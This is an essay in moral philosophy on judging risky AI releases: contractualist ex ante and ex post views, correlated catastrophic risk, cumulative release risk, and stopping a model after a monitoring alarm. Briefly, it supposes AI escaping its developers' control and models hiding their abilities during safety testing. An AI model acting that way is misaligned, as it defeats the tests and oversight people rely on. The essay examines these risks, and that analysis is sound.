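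Sune Holm, who defends the ex post view, has replied that bans also harm people. As Suikkanen explains the reply, aviation saves lives and prevents other serious burdens, so the people whom a ban would harm have strong complaints too. If the medicines assistant prevented twenty serious injuries by catching mistaken prescriptions, somebody would have a 5-point complaint whether or not the company released it. When complaints are equally strong, many contractualists choose the option that leaves fewer people with them, so they could permit the release. They still could not permit an app that carried the same risks but only amused people or saved them a little time.

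Holm also answers Frick's charge that the ex post view is inconsistent. Frick says that a child who takes Vaccine 2 alone and dies has no complaint, so she should not have one just because a million others took it too. Holm separates the wrongness of an act from the wrongness of deciding on it. On this view, the mass vaccination is wrong because some child will die, and the authorities should decide against it because they know this. When only one child is vaccinated, they may decide correctly and still turn out to have done the wrong thing. This removes the inconsistency, but it means judging acts in hindsight while still judging decisions by what people could foresee.

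### The chance that anyone is hurt

Other defenders try to make the ex post view less strict by counting a possible victim's complaint at full strength only when somebody is certain to be harmed. Sophia Reibetanz Moreau imagines a hundred laborers about to till a field that contains one hidden mine. Only you can remove it, and doing so would give you pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury one of them will otherwise suffer. On the ex ante view, each laborer's complaint is only a tenth as strong as yours, so you may leave the mine there. Reibetanz Moreau disagrees because you know that somebody will step on it, but she would discount the complaint if you did not know this. Steuwer objects that a tiny change in the odds can then make a huge difference to how much a complaint counts. When a coin toss decides which of two people is injured, somebody is certain to be hurt. That is no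 longer certain if the coin might land on its edge and spare both, though the choice is morally much the same.

A natural remedy is to discount the complaint by the chance that anybody will suffer the harm. Rüger favors something like this and finds similar proposals in Joe Horton's work and in Otsuka's *Risking life and limb* (2015). Otsuka's examples, as Steuwer retells them, include the dust cloud and the giant wheel, each of which would kill one of forty million Californians. In both, the government can save that person by choosing a measure that will make a Florida man, Bob Johnson, lose his leg, and Otsuka thinks it should. In a third example, a separate gun points at each Californian and has a one-in-forty-million chance of firing. The chance that at least one person dies is 63 percent, that at least two die 26 percent, and that at least three die 8 percent. On the discounted view,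 whoever turns out worst off has a complaint against death at 63 percent of full strength, the next person has a complaint at 26 percent, and so on. Added together, all these chances equal one expected death, the same as with the wheel.

Endörfer similarly treats a harm as foreseeable once each of n people faces a risk of about one in n, and equates this with near certainty that somebody will suffer it. If the risks are independent, this overstates the probability, which is 63 percent, as in the example of the guns. The chance of at least one injury reaches 99 percent only when the expected number of injuries is about 4.6.

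For a product with a billion users, discounting lowers the worst-off user's complaint only from 5 points to about 4.9998. To bring it below the 0.001 points that each user gains, the company would have to reduce the chance that anyone is injured to less than one in 5,000, which means a risk of less than one in five trillion for each user.

But the company could offer the assistant to 10,000 people at a time. The chance of an injury in each group would be one in 10,000, and the discounted complaint would be only 0.0005. On this view the company could make 100,000 such releases, though it could not release the same product to the same billion people at once. Steuwer makes this objection with an example in which polluted water will make every Californian lose a little finger, and the only antidote carries a one-in-forty-million risk of death. The state government may not use the antidote, because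 somebody would quite likely die. But Santa Barbara County has only 450,000 residents and a roughly 1 percent chance of a death, so it may use the antidote, as may every other county of that size. Steuwer asks whom the state would be wronging if no county would be wronging anyone. A defender of discounting can reasonably tell a company that plans all its releases together to count them as one. But the counties have no common planner, and I cannot see what the defender should say about them.

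Discounting also makes the verdict depend on how deaths cluster. Steuwer imagines a gas with a one-in-forty-million chance of killing every Californian. Like the wheel, it causes one expected death, but the complaint of whoever turns out worst off is discounted to one forty-millionth of its full weight, so the discounted view permits the gas and forbids the wheel. Its defenders could avoid this by adding up the forty million discounted complaints. But then they would also have to permit leaving a man in agony in a television transmitter room so that millions of football fans can watch a match without interruption.

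Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, replies that ex post contractualists should not want to treat equal expected losses equally. Suppose someone must either fire a revolver with one loaded chamber in six at a man, or destroy a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. Zameska would destroy the box, because we owe justification only to people who exist. If the box is empty, firing the revolver would endanger a real man for nobody's sake. But the chamber may be empty too, and then destroying the box protects nobody from death. The argument also seems to favor destroying the box even if it might contain a hundred people. Zameska admits that this looks implausible, but blames contractualism's general refusal to add up different people's complaints. A company that could afford only one safeguard would face the same choice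 if it had to protect either one known patient or everyone with a rare combination of illnesses, which a hundred patients might have or nobody might.

### Harm suffered and risk endured

Suikkanen leaves the victim's complaint at full strength and gives everyone who was put at risk a second complaint, about the risk itself. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith and the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still object to the risk. If it does fire, Smith has two objections, one to the harm and one to the risk. Contractualists accept adding these together because both belong to the same person.

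In Mass Vaccination, a child who gets Vaccine 1 can object to the paralyzed leg and to having faced it with certainty. A child who dies after Vaccine 2 can object to dying and to having faced a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. Suikkanen argues that the first pair of objections may be the stronger, but does not put numbers on them. On Rüger's scale, the leg costs 2 points and death costs 10, both measured from full health. If k is the weight of a point of expected loss compared with a point actually lost, the complaints are:

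Against Vaccine 1: 2 + k × 2

Against Vaccine 2: 10 + k × 0.01

The first is larger only if k is more than about 4, which means that facing a loss counts more than about four times as heavily as suffering it. That is hard to believe, because Smith surely has a stronger complaint about being shot than about having been in danger.

Suikkanen points out that some weighting of risk will produce whatever verdicts about such cases turn out to be plausible. That protects the theory from counterexamples, but it also means the theory gives little guidance to anyone who doesn't already know the answer. As k grows, the harm people actually suffer matters less and less, until the theory gives the same verdicts as the ex ante view.

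For the assistant with a billion users, k would have to be about 5,000. But contractualists judge general principles as well as single acts, so Suikkanen has a better reply. Suppose one rule covers a thousand products like the assistant, and everybody uses all of them. Each person would lose a full point if the products were banned, and a k of just over 4 would again be enough to permit them. If the rule covered more than 5,000 products, each person would lose more from the ban than a victim loses from an injury, and even the simple ex post view would permit the products. This is probably the best answer to the objection from ordinary activities. However, somebody has to decide which products belong under one rule, and the answer doesn't work for people who use none of them.

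### A complaint that belongs to nobody yet

Steuwer doubts that the ex post view justifies anything to anyone when chance has not yet picked the victim. He imagines the president apologizing in advance to the person a policy will kill. "Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara" refers to one particular person, and so does "the Californian with the genetic predisposition," even if nobody can find her. But if the policy is to spin the wheel, "the Californian who is going to die" does not yet refer to anyone. If the government sacrifices Bob Johnson's leg to avoid spinning the wheel, nobody will ever be able to tell him whose life that saved. An ex post contractualist can reply that death is just as bad for someone whom chance picks at the last moment.

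Steuwer's distinction between real chance and ignorance would be of little use if every event were determined, because every victim would then have been certain to be harmed from the start. He answers that whether something is a matter of chance depends on the level of description. The exact force on a coin may determine how it lands, but nobody can choose to flip it with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons. At the level of the actions people can choose, coin tosses and car crashes are matters of chance, while a fatal allergic reaction may not be. Steuwer can therefore permit roads and air travel without permitting everything that looks safe to people who don't know enough.

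His theory is harder to accept in other cases. If the wheel released ten balls and killed ten people, he would still save Bob Johnson's leg, because each Californian's risk would be only one in four million. He argues that a risk that small would not justify any of them in refusing to call Bob an ambulance. Like Frick, he accepts that at some number of deaths the total has to override individual complaints, but he does not say how many.

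Steuwer's verdict on the medicines assistant depends on how the assistant fails. If it words its answers partly at random and very occasionally gives any user a wrong dose, each user has only a tiny complaint, and the company is permitted to release it to a billion people. If it always gives the wrong dose to people with a certain rare liver condition, and ten users have that condition and will follow the advice, those ten have complaints at full strength even before anyone knows who they are. The expected number of injuries is the same in both cases, and the company might not know at release which kind of fault its product has.

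## Risks that would strike everyone at once

The faults considered so far would make the medicines assistant injure its users one at a time. A more capable AI system might instead escape its developers' control and kill a whole population, or it might kill nobody. This is an extreme example of a *correlated risk*, one whose harms strike many people together or nobody. Risks are *independent* when one person's fate gives no information about anyone else's. Many people would find the risk of catastrophe worse than independent risks with the same expected number of deaths, but it is not worse on either the ex ante view or the discounted version of the ex post view.

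### Equal odds, different outcomes

Suppose each of a million people has a 0.1 percent chance of dying. In one case the deaths are independent, as with Frick's Vaccine 2, and in the other a single event kills everybody or nobody. Death again counts as a loss of 10 points for a person on Rüger's scale.

| | Independent deaths | Shared catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk | 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent |
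| Expected deaths | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Most likely result | between 900 and 1,100 deaths | no deaths |
| Chance that nobody dies | less than one in 10⁴³⁴ | 99.9 percent |
| Each person's expected loss | 0.01 points | 0.01 points |
| Strongest discounted complaint | 10 points | 0.01 points |

The two cases are equivalent on the ex ante view, which depends only on each person's prospects, because those prospects are the same in both. They are also equivalent under Harsanyi's sum, since the expected loss is 10,000 points in each case.

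When the ex post view discounts complaints, it gives a weaker objection to the catastrophe than to independent deaths, even though it takes into account the outcome in which everyone dies. The same reasoning permits Steuwer's gas, which would probably kill nobody, and forbids the wheel, which is certain to kill someone. The worst-off person's complaint keeps almost its full strength when the deaths are independent, but only a thousandth of it when everyone lives or dies together.

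Suppose an AI product would improve the life of each of eight billion people by 0.001 points, but had a one-in-20,000 chance of killing them all. Each person's expected loss is 0.0005 points, half the gain, so the ex ante view permits the release despite 400,000 expected deaths. The discounted ex post view permits it too. If the product would instead kill about 400,000 people scattered around the world, the ex ante view would still permit the release, but the discounted ex post view would forbid it. Harsanyi's sum permits both versions if everybody benefits and forbids both if only a billion people do, because the total gain of one million points is then smaller than the expected loss of four million.

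### Spreading risks and counting deaths

Decision analysts and economists have studied the same choice without appealing to complaints. They use *catastrophe aversion* to mean preferring a narrower spread in the number of deaths when the expected number stays the same. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that this preference conflicts with another that sounds just as reasonable, the preference for sharing risks equally.

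Two people are enough to see why. One option kills Ann for certain and spares Bob, while the other gives each of them an independent one-in-two chance of dying. Someone who wants to share risks equally prefers the second option. But the first always causes one death, whereas the second causes none, one or two, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If u(d) is the value of an outcome with d deaths, preferring the second option means that:

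¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) > u(1)

u(0) − u(1) > u(1) − u(2)

The second line follows from the first and means that the first death matters more than the second. If every further death matters less than the one before, a million deaths are less than a thousand times as bad as a thousand deaths. A planner who reasons this way should prefer the shared catastrophe to the scattered deaths. The derivation assumes the planner's values depend only on how many people die. A planner could avoid the conflict by caring about equal risks for their own sake and, separately, about the size of the disaster.

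Keeney also assumed that risks are independent. If a coin toss decided whether Ann or Bob died, their chances would be equal and there would still be exactly one death. Bernard and colleagues (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, extended his result to risks linked in this or other ways. But an AI developer may not know how its system's failures are linked. Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, give the example of a planner who can make two of three buildings earthquake-proof or give all three a two-thirds chance of standing. Under the first plan, one building always falls. Under the second, one falls on average, but depending on the ground beneath them, the buildings might fall one at a time or all together. Blanchet and colleagues prove that, in Keeney's model, sharing protection more equally always increases this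 kind of uncertainty.

Most people seem to favor the narrower spread. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, a 1982 reply to Keeney, reports on a choice between the certain loss of one unidentified person out of N and an independent 1/N risk for each of the N. A majority showed catastrophe aversion, preferring the certain loss. However, that choice involves only a handful of deaths, so it is weak evidence about how people would compare a thousand deaths with a small chance of a million.

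Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, defends the opposite ranking. For each possible outcome, his method finds the welfare level that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. It then averages these levels across outcomes. Suppose a planner who dislikes inequality finds the level by averaging the square roots of people's welfare and squaring the result. If Ann has 10 and Bob is dead, the level is 2.5, so a hazard that is certain to kill exactly one of them scores 2.5. Independent even chances of death score 3.75, and an even chance that both live or both die scores 5. Applied to the million people, the method lowers the score from 10 to about 9.98 for the independent deaths but only to 9.99 for the catastrophe, so it counts the catastrophe as half as bad.

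Fleurbaey's reason is that when everybody shares one fate, nobody ends up worse off than anyone else. The population is then like a single person taking a gamble, and he sees no justification for being more cautious on people's behalf than their own interests require. He calls the contrary intuition an "illusion" and suggests that people are actually worrying about later generations, whom a planner can include in the population. That answer doesn't fit extinction well, because his model has a fixed population. After an extinction, the later generations would never exist, and the model cannot count their absence as a loss.

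Because the method compares everybody within each outcome, its assessment of a gamble that only living people take can depend, awkwardly, on how well the dead lived. Fleurbaey finds this less strange than it sounds, since many people think it would be especially bad to leave future generations worse off than their ancestors.

### Arthur's donation and the volcano

Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, considers a choice between reducing the risk of a catastrophe and helping people who are certain to die without help. In one example, a philanthropist can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients or fund AI security research. The research would reduce the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills all hundred million inhabitants of a country from one in a million to one in two million. On average, that would save fifty lives, five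 times as many as the treatment.

On the ex ante view, the research improves each inhabitant's chance of survival by only five in ten million, so the patients' claims are far stronger. If the inhabitants' risks were independent, an ex post contractualist could still favor the research, because it would reduce the expected deaths from a hundred to fifty. Arthur could tell the patients that he was letting them die to save about fifty others. But if the risk is of a single catastrophe, he is almost certain that nobody would die for lack of the research. Each inhabitant's complaint is therefore discounted by 99.99995 percent, and Curran concludes that Arthur must treat the patients on the ex post view too.

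Some philosophers let people add up complaints as long as each one is serious enough compared with the strongest complaint on the other side. Curran argues that this doesn't help. Suppose Harry can save a choking child only by crossing a road with poor visibility, at a tiny risk of being killed. It would be wrong for him to let the child choke to avoid that risk. Curran infers that a complaint about a tiny risk of death is too slight to compete with a complaint about near-certain death, no matter how many people have it.

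An objector suggested asking whether the complaints are serious enough before discounting them for improbability, so that the inhabitants' complaints, like the patients', would be about death. Curran answers that an islander's remote chance of being killed by a crashing plane would then make everyone's interest in a convenient flight path irrelevant, which is what discounting was meant to avoid. Still, she does not regard her conclusion as a clear victory for contractualism. She thinks a plausible theory should forbid letting a train kill a man to spare its passengers a delay and permit people to work on preventing catastrophes, but she suspects that no theory can consistently do both.

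In a 2025 chapter, *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran considers a volcano with a 0.05 percent chance of erupting and killing the ten million people in a city. A government can pay either for engineering works that would protect them all or for treatment that would save one dying patient, Donald. The works save 5,000 lives on average, and most people would think the government ought to build them. But the eruption would strike everyone at once, so both ex ante and ex post contractualism seem to favor Donald.

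Curran's first reply is to judge a whole programme of protection instead of a single project. A government that protects enough cities can reasonably expect to save one of them. But if all the risks were independent and as small as this one, it would have to protect about 2,400 cities for a 70 percent chance of saving at least one, and about 9,200 for a 99 percent chance. Curran concedes that a 70 percent chance of saving lives seems well worth having, even though it falls short of the near certainty her reply requires. A useless project could also pass if it were added to a programme that was already justified.

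Her second reply is that it matters why the chance of saving anyone is small. Earthquake-resistant buildings reliably save lives in an earthquake, and the longer they stand, the more likely they are to go through one. Attempts to influence the distant future have a small chance of success because people cannot control it, and taking a longer view doesn't improve that chance. By the same reasoning, a safeguard known to stop a rare AI failure would be easier to justify than research that might not work at all.

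### The taxi and the Faust parameter

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström starts with a risk shared by a smaller group. He imagines someone riding in a taxi with their two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to open. The driver offers to jump the gap to save five minutes, but any sensible passenger would refuse because there is a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

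Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to decide whether to release the language model GPT-5. He thinks three differences strengthen Altman's duty to hold back: nobody has a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe, the stakes are far greater, and the driver at least asks his passengers. The greater stakes support this duty less clearly than the other two differences do, because a widely used AI model could also bring far larger benefits than a slightly faster taxi ride. They strengthen the duty only if the possible harm grows by more than the benefits do.

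Häggström accepts that no activity is entirely free of catastrophic risk, and he would not object to a release with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilization. If the chance is one in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. Also counting the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in future raises the number to ten billion. He doesn't rest his case on either figure, because decision theorists disagree about how to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses, and because he thinks the danger to people now alive is reason enough to act.

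The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that everyone state a *Faust parameter*, the highest probability of human extinction they would accept in exchange for continuing to develop AI. His own is 2 percent. He argues that other things threaten humanity too, and that AI might save us from them. Häggström does not give his own number, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

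At a 2 percent chance of extinction, the dispute about correlated risks hardly matters, because both contractualist views and Harsanyi's sum would forbid the imaginary AI product. Each person's expected loss is 0.2 points, two hundred times the 0.001 points the product offered. The views permit the product only if the chance of extinction is below one in 10,000. Aaronson's argument would still satisfy the ex ante view if its factual premise were true, because AI that removed more than two percentage points of other extinction risk would improve everyone's chance of survival.

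That would not amount to consent. In medicine, informed consent means that a patient can refuse. If every person on Earth could veto a project that affected them, almost no large project would go ahead. Häggström reports the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's objection that under any weaker rule, some people would bear the risk without being able to opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. This is more realistic, although a national election gives no vote to the foreigners who share the risk.

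### Two percent, thirty-five times

Aaronson's 2 percent limit applies to AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release, because GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new version of their competitors could then each carry that much risk. If each release independently carries a 2 percent risk, catastrophe becomes more likely than not at the 35th release, when the chance of having survived them all falls to 0.98³⁵, or 49.3 percent.

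The verdict therefore depends on whether one is judging a release, a developer or an industry. If five companies make seven releases each, all at the 2 percent limit, each company imposes a total risk of about 13 percent and the industry about 51 percent. Keeping the industry's total to 2 percent would require a limit of about 0.06 percent per release. No single company can enforce that limit on its competitors, so it would take a government or an agreement between the companies. Looking ahead only one release at a time would miss the accumulated risk, because if humanity survives the first 34 releases, the risk from the next is again only 2 percent. A limit on future risk has to cover all the releases that developers still intend to make.

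Curran's idea of judging whole programmes works against the developers here. When each release is judged alone, everyone's complaint about death is discounted by 98 percent, but when all 35 releases are judged together, the discount is only 49 percent.

The calculation assumes that each release carries an independent risk. Suppose instead that all the models have a 2 percent chance of sharing a fatal flaw, which would cause a catastrophe at the first release. If that release went safely, the later ones would too, so the total risk would stay at 2 percent. The real figure could lie anywhere between 2 percent and the calculated total, or higher if more capable models are also more dangerous. A developer who wants to treat later releases as safer needs evidence that earlier ones would have exposed the same flaw.

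### A record that only survivors can read

Under an ex post standard, a release that killed everyone would be wrong, but nobody would be left to judge it. No release that people can look back on has caused extinction, so every one of them passes the standard in that respect. Liability would also come too late, because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

Häggström's historical parallel is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and judged this very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable." The test went ahead. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge did not know it then, and the good outcome did not make their decision any more careful.

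Humanity has also survived every AI release so far. Häggström thinks this reveals little about the companies' safety tests, because the models have not yet been capable enough to seriously challenge those tests. More generally, estimates of extinction risk are hard to check against experience. A weather forecaster who often gives a 2 percent chance of rain can check whether it rains on about one such day in fifty. People who estimate the risk of extinction can't do the same, because their records will never include an extinction, whether the true risk was 2 percent or one in a billion. Since anyone who consults the record is bound to find survival, one could argue that survival is no evidence of safety at all.

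That conclusion goes too far, because survival is still some evidence of safety. The philosopher John Leslie gave the example of a prisoner who is still alive after a large firing squad has shot at him. He could not have observed his own death, but he has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. The same reasoning applies to a thousand hypothetical worlds that each make 35 AI releases. In 500 of them, every release carries a 2 percent risk of extinction, and in the other 500 the releases carry no risk. All the safe worlds survive, along with about 247 of the dangerous ones, so 67 percent of the surviving worlds are safe. Survivors who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now be 67 percent confident that they live in a safe world.

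Nearly all the people now consulting the record of AI releases were alive before the first one, so their position is like that of the prisoner, who existed before the shots. The case of an ancient asteroid strike that could have prevented humans from evolving is different, since nobody existed before it, and philosophers disagree about how to reason there.

Their evidence is still weak, especially about small risks. If the dangerous worlds carried a risk of only 0.1 percent per release, surviving all 35 would raise the survivors' confidence from 50 to just 51 percent. Yet with eight billion people, a 0.1 percent risk of extinction means eight million expected deaths from each release.

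Survivors can learn more from accidents that fell short of catastrophe, because people live to record those. Such accidents are most useful as evidence when a fatal failure would usually follow many smaller ones. Häggström fears that AI models may soon be able to hide their abilities during testing, and a model that could do so might cause no small accidents before the fatal one.

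## Risk that rises after the decision

Small accidents and other warnings make people safer only if somebody acts on them. The company behind the medicines assistant got such a warning in the pharmacist's letter and left the assistant running. It could argue in its defense that the risk was low on release day, but a similar case with numbers shows why that is not enough.

### An alarm after three months

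A company thinks there is a 2 percent chance that its new model has a dangerous flaw. Only a flawed model can cause a catastrophe, and it has a 10 percent chance of doing so over its planned period of use, though never in the first three months. The company's *risk threshold*, a stated limit on the probability or expected amount of harm, is a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe. The model's risk is 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2 percent, so the company releases it.

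After three months, a monitoring system checks the model. The system sounds an alarm for 80 percent of flawed models, but also for 5 percent of sound ones. Out of 100,000 releases like this one, the company should expect:

| | Alarm | No alarm | All releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed models | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Sound models | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| All models | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |
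| Catastrophes if every model keeps running | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Conditional risk | 2.5 percent | 0.04 percent | 0.2 percent |

An alarm raises the conditional risk to about 2.5 percent, five times the limit, and no alarm lowers it to about 0.04 percent. About three alarms in four are false, so the model is probably sound even after an alarm.

If the company plans to continue whatever happens, the total risk is 0.2 percent, which meets the limit set at the start. If it plans to stop on an alarm, and stopping removes the danger, only the 40 catastrophes in the "no alarm" column remain, and the total risk falls to 0.04 percent. A regulator who looks only at the total on release day would accept either plan, although the first involves running 6,500 models at five times the risk limit. The conditional-risk standard permits only the plan to stop on an alarm. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power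 and spaceflight use some rules of this kind.

### Every branch and the average

Keeping to the limit after every possible finding guarantees keeping to it at the start. Suppose exactly one of n findings will arrive, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and no harm can happen before then. Let r₁ be the conditional risk after the first finding, given what the company plans to do about it, and so on. The risk at the start is the average:

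R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

If none of the conditional risks is above the limit L, then R is at most p₁L + p₂L + … + pₙL. The probabilities add up to 1, so this sum is L. If there are several rounds of findings, the same argument applies to the last round and then to each earlier round in turn.

The converse is false, as the alarm shows. The risk is 2.46 percent if the alarm sounds, which has a probability of 6.5 percent, and 0.043 percent if it doesn't, so the average is 0.2 percent. A low average can include a far worse branch than this. No term in the sum can exceed R, so if R is within the limit L, the conditional risk after a finding with probability p can be as high as L/p. A limit at the start therefore restricts what a company may do after a rare warning less than after a common one. For an alarm with a 6.5 percent chance of sounding, the risk afterward could be as high as 7.7 percent.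 A finding with a 0.5 percent chance could make catastrophe certain, and the release would still pass.

The company also has to count any risk of harm before the first findings arrive. If the risk is 0.3 percent in the first three months and 0.4 percent afterwards on every branch, the total risk at release is about 0.7 percent, which exceeds the limit even though each later branch meets it. The conditional-risk standard therefore has to apply on release day as well as afterwards.

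The standard can also permit a release that the company would otherwise have to cancel. Suppose the chance of a flaw is 10 percent. If the company would continue even after an alarm, the release carries a 1 percent risk, twice the limit. If it would stop after an alarm, the risk falls to 0.2 percent at the start and 0.23 percent once the company has seen no alarm, so the release is acceptable if the company can be relied on to stop.

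The ex ante view, properly applied, also favors stopping. Suppose that running the model after the third month is worth 1 point to each person, and that a catastrophe would leave each person 100 points worse off. Continuing despite an alarm has an expected value of 1 − 0.2, or 0.8 points per person. Stopping on an alarm gives up the benefit in 6.5 percent of cases but reduces the expected loss from catastrophe to 0.04, so its expected value is 0.935 − 0.04, or about 0.895. Everyone has better prospects under the second plan, so the ex ante Pareto principle rules out the first. A company that defends continuing by citing the original odds has compared it only with never releasing the model, and has left out the option of releasing the model and stopping on an alarm.

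For anyone who only adds up expected gains and losses, the best plan on release day does not conflict with the best choice later, because that plan consists of the best choice after each finding. Conflicts arise for people who also care about something else, such as a fixed limit on risk or a fair chance for everyone.

### A coin that has already landed

Diamond preferred tossing a coin for the single dose of medicine because it gives the second patient "a fair shake." He thought that society, unlike an individual, should care about "the process of choice" as well as the result. But once the coin has landed and the first patient has won, giving her the medicine leaves the second patient with no chance, while another toss would make their chances equal again.

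The legal scholars Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, present a worse version of this problem, which they take from the philosopher John Broome. A planner tosses a coin to decide which of two people gets 100 points, and each extra toss uses up one point. She scores a policy by the total of the two people's expected points minus half the gap between those expectations. Once the coin has landed, one person is due all 100 points, so stopping scores 100 − 50, or 50. Tossing again scores 99, because 99 points would remain and both people would have an equal chance of getting them. The same comparison favors another toss each time, until only 2 points remain.

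For Adler and Sanchirico, this is a reason to take the ex post view. They call a decision-maker time-inconsistent if she makes a plan for a situation she fully foresees, then rejects the plan when the situation arises, though her goals haven't changed. An example is someone who buys an umbrella for tomorrow's rain, then wants to return it and wear a poncho when it rains. Changing course because of new information is consistent if the original plan provided for it. A company that planned to stop on an alarm is therefore consistent when it stops, but a company is inconsistent if it promises its customers uninterrupted service because a 0.2 percent risk is acceptable and then finds a 2.5 percent risk intolerable.

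Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, examined which rules for social choice depend on when people apply them. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two choices an official will face. After heads, she can give Ann and Ben 3 points each, or Ann 10 and Ben 2. After tails, the options are the same with the names swapped. An official who wants to do the best for whoever is worse off will give them 3 points each if she decides after the toss. If she decides beforehand, she will choose the unequal options, because they give each person 6 points on average. A utilitarian chooses the unequal options both times, because they total 12 points rather than 6.

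Myerson proved that a rule must be utilitarian if it gives the same result whether applied early or late and never selects an option when another would be better for everyone. A weaker condition, which lets early and late decisions differ as long as nobody loses by deciding early, allows egalitarian rules. Timing also matters under a fixed risk limit. A company that decides on release day can approve running the model after an alarm, but it could not approve this if it waited for the alarm before deciding.

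The economist Peter Hammond thinks people should base decisions on what still lies ahead. In an interview, Hammond (2019) recalls being uneasy that an allocation can start out equal in expectation and almost never end up equal. In 1980, he realized that his earlier idea about consistent planning also applied to decisions involving chance. The idea is to treat whatever part of a decision still lies ahead as a decision problem in its own right. If choices in that part must always agree with the original plan, the planner has to value each outcome separately and average the values, which for social decisions means taking the ex post view. On population, he similarly thinks the welfare of long-dead ancestors should not affect today's decisions, because nobody can change it.

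In an earlier essay, *Utilitarianism, uncertainty and information* (1982), Hammond compared planners who lack this consistency to a potential drug addict, who would be wise to foresee the addiction and avoid the drug. Once the alarm has sounded, the 93.5 percent chance that it would stay silent is irrelevant to what happens next. That is a good reason to use the 2.5 percent risk after the alarm instead of the 0.2 percent risk estimated beforehand. It does not show that 0.5 percent, or any other fixed number, is the right limit, because continuing also has future benefits.

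### You had your chance

In 1989, the economist Mark Machina gave the best-known reply to this way of reasoning. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) retell his example in *When Fair Isn't Fair*. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abby and Ben, and she would rather toss a coin than choose one of them herself. Abby wins the toss. Ben points out that, by his mother's own standard, another toss would be better than giving Abby the treat. His mother answers, "sorry kid, you had your chance."

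She takes into account a risk that Ben has already run. The philosopher Edward McClennen called people who stick to their original plan in this way *resolute*. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, contrast them with *myopic* choosers, who do whatever looks best at the moment, and *sophisticated* ones, who predict their later choices and plan around them. A myopic mother might keep tossing the coin. A sophisticated mother who knew she would give in to Ben might not toss it at all.

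Bradley and Stefánsson defend the mother's answer. If she tosses once more whenever Abby wins the first toss, Ben's chance becomes three-quarters and Abby's a quarter, so the extra toss would spoil the fairness of the first. They also think a fair chance may be good for a person even if that person loses. If so, having had the chance can count as part of the outcome, and someone who looks only ahead still has a reason to respect the toss. Hammond is similarly open to including equality of opportunity in people's welfare.

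Sticking to a procedure also protects people from favoritism. The economist James Mirrlees, discussing Diamond's example, remarks that he would probably suspect the government of bias if it never gave him a good job, but not if he knew it was utilitarian. Ben's mother has a similar reason not to grant another toss to whichever child argues better.

A company that continues after the alarm can't justify itself by telling people that they, too, had their chance, even though each of them did have a 99.8 percent chance of escaping catastrophe. The mother had to disappoint one child, and another toss would have taken the treat away from its fair winner. If the company stops, nobody loses anything they won from someone else in a fair draw. The company also learned something about the model from the alarm, but the mother learned nothing about the treat from the toss. If she had noticed afterward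 that the treat was moldy, the fairness of the toss would have been no reason to give it to Abby.

Having once had good odds can therefore justify accepting a loss that somebody had to bear, if a fair draw decided who would bear it, but it can't justify a danger that the company can still prevent. Frick's Decomposition Test has the same implication.

Bradley and Stefánsson do not defend resoluteness in every case either. They discuss an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or green in unknown proportions. A bet on "black or green" wins with a probability of two-thirds. A bet on "red or green" wins with a probability between one-third and 1, so people who like known odds often prefer the first bet. Suppose they then learn that the ball drawn is not green. The first bet now wins only on black, with a probability anywhere from 0 to two-thirds, so its odds are no longer known. Bradley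 and Stefánsson find no lasting benefit in sticking with it, and think that doing so would mean ignoring the new information, much as a company does when it ignores its alarm.

Cautious rules can also lead to reversals. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, consider a committee of experts that chooses one policy over another if every expert expects it to do better. If the experts disagree, the committee takes the lowest result any of them expects from each policy and chooses the policy for which that result is highest. They point out that this rule can be inconsistent over time when some of the uncertainty is resolved midway.

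The urn shows how this can happen. Suppose one expert thinks the 60 balls are all green and another thinks they are all black. The committee first bets on "black or green," which both experts give a two-thirds chance, rather than "red or green," which the second expert gives only one-third. After learning that the ball is not green, the first expert gives the committee's bet no chance, while the lowest estimate for the other bet is still one-third, so the committee wants to switch. A safety board that uses such a rule should work out before a release what it would do after each possible finding.

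### Changing the tickets after the draw

Andreoni and colleagues tested whether people stick to their original standard of fairness after learning more. In a laboratory at the University of California, San Diego, 702 participants divided lottery tickets between pairs of poor Kenyan families. A computer had already allocated ten of the twenty tickets, and the participant allocated the other ten. The family with the winning ticket received a $10 donation. If the computer had given one family eight tickets and the other two, a participant could equalize their overall chances by giving the first family two and the second eight.

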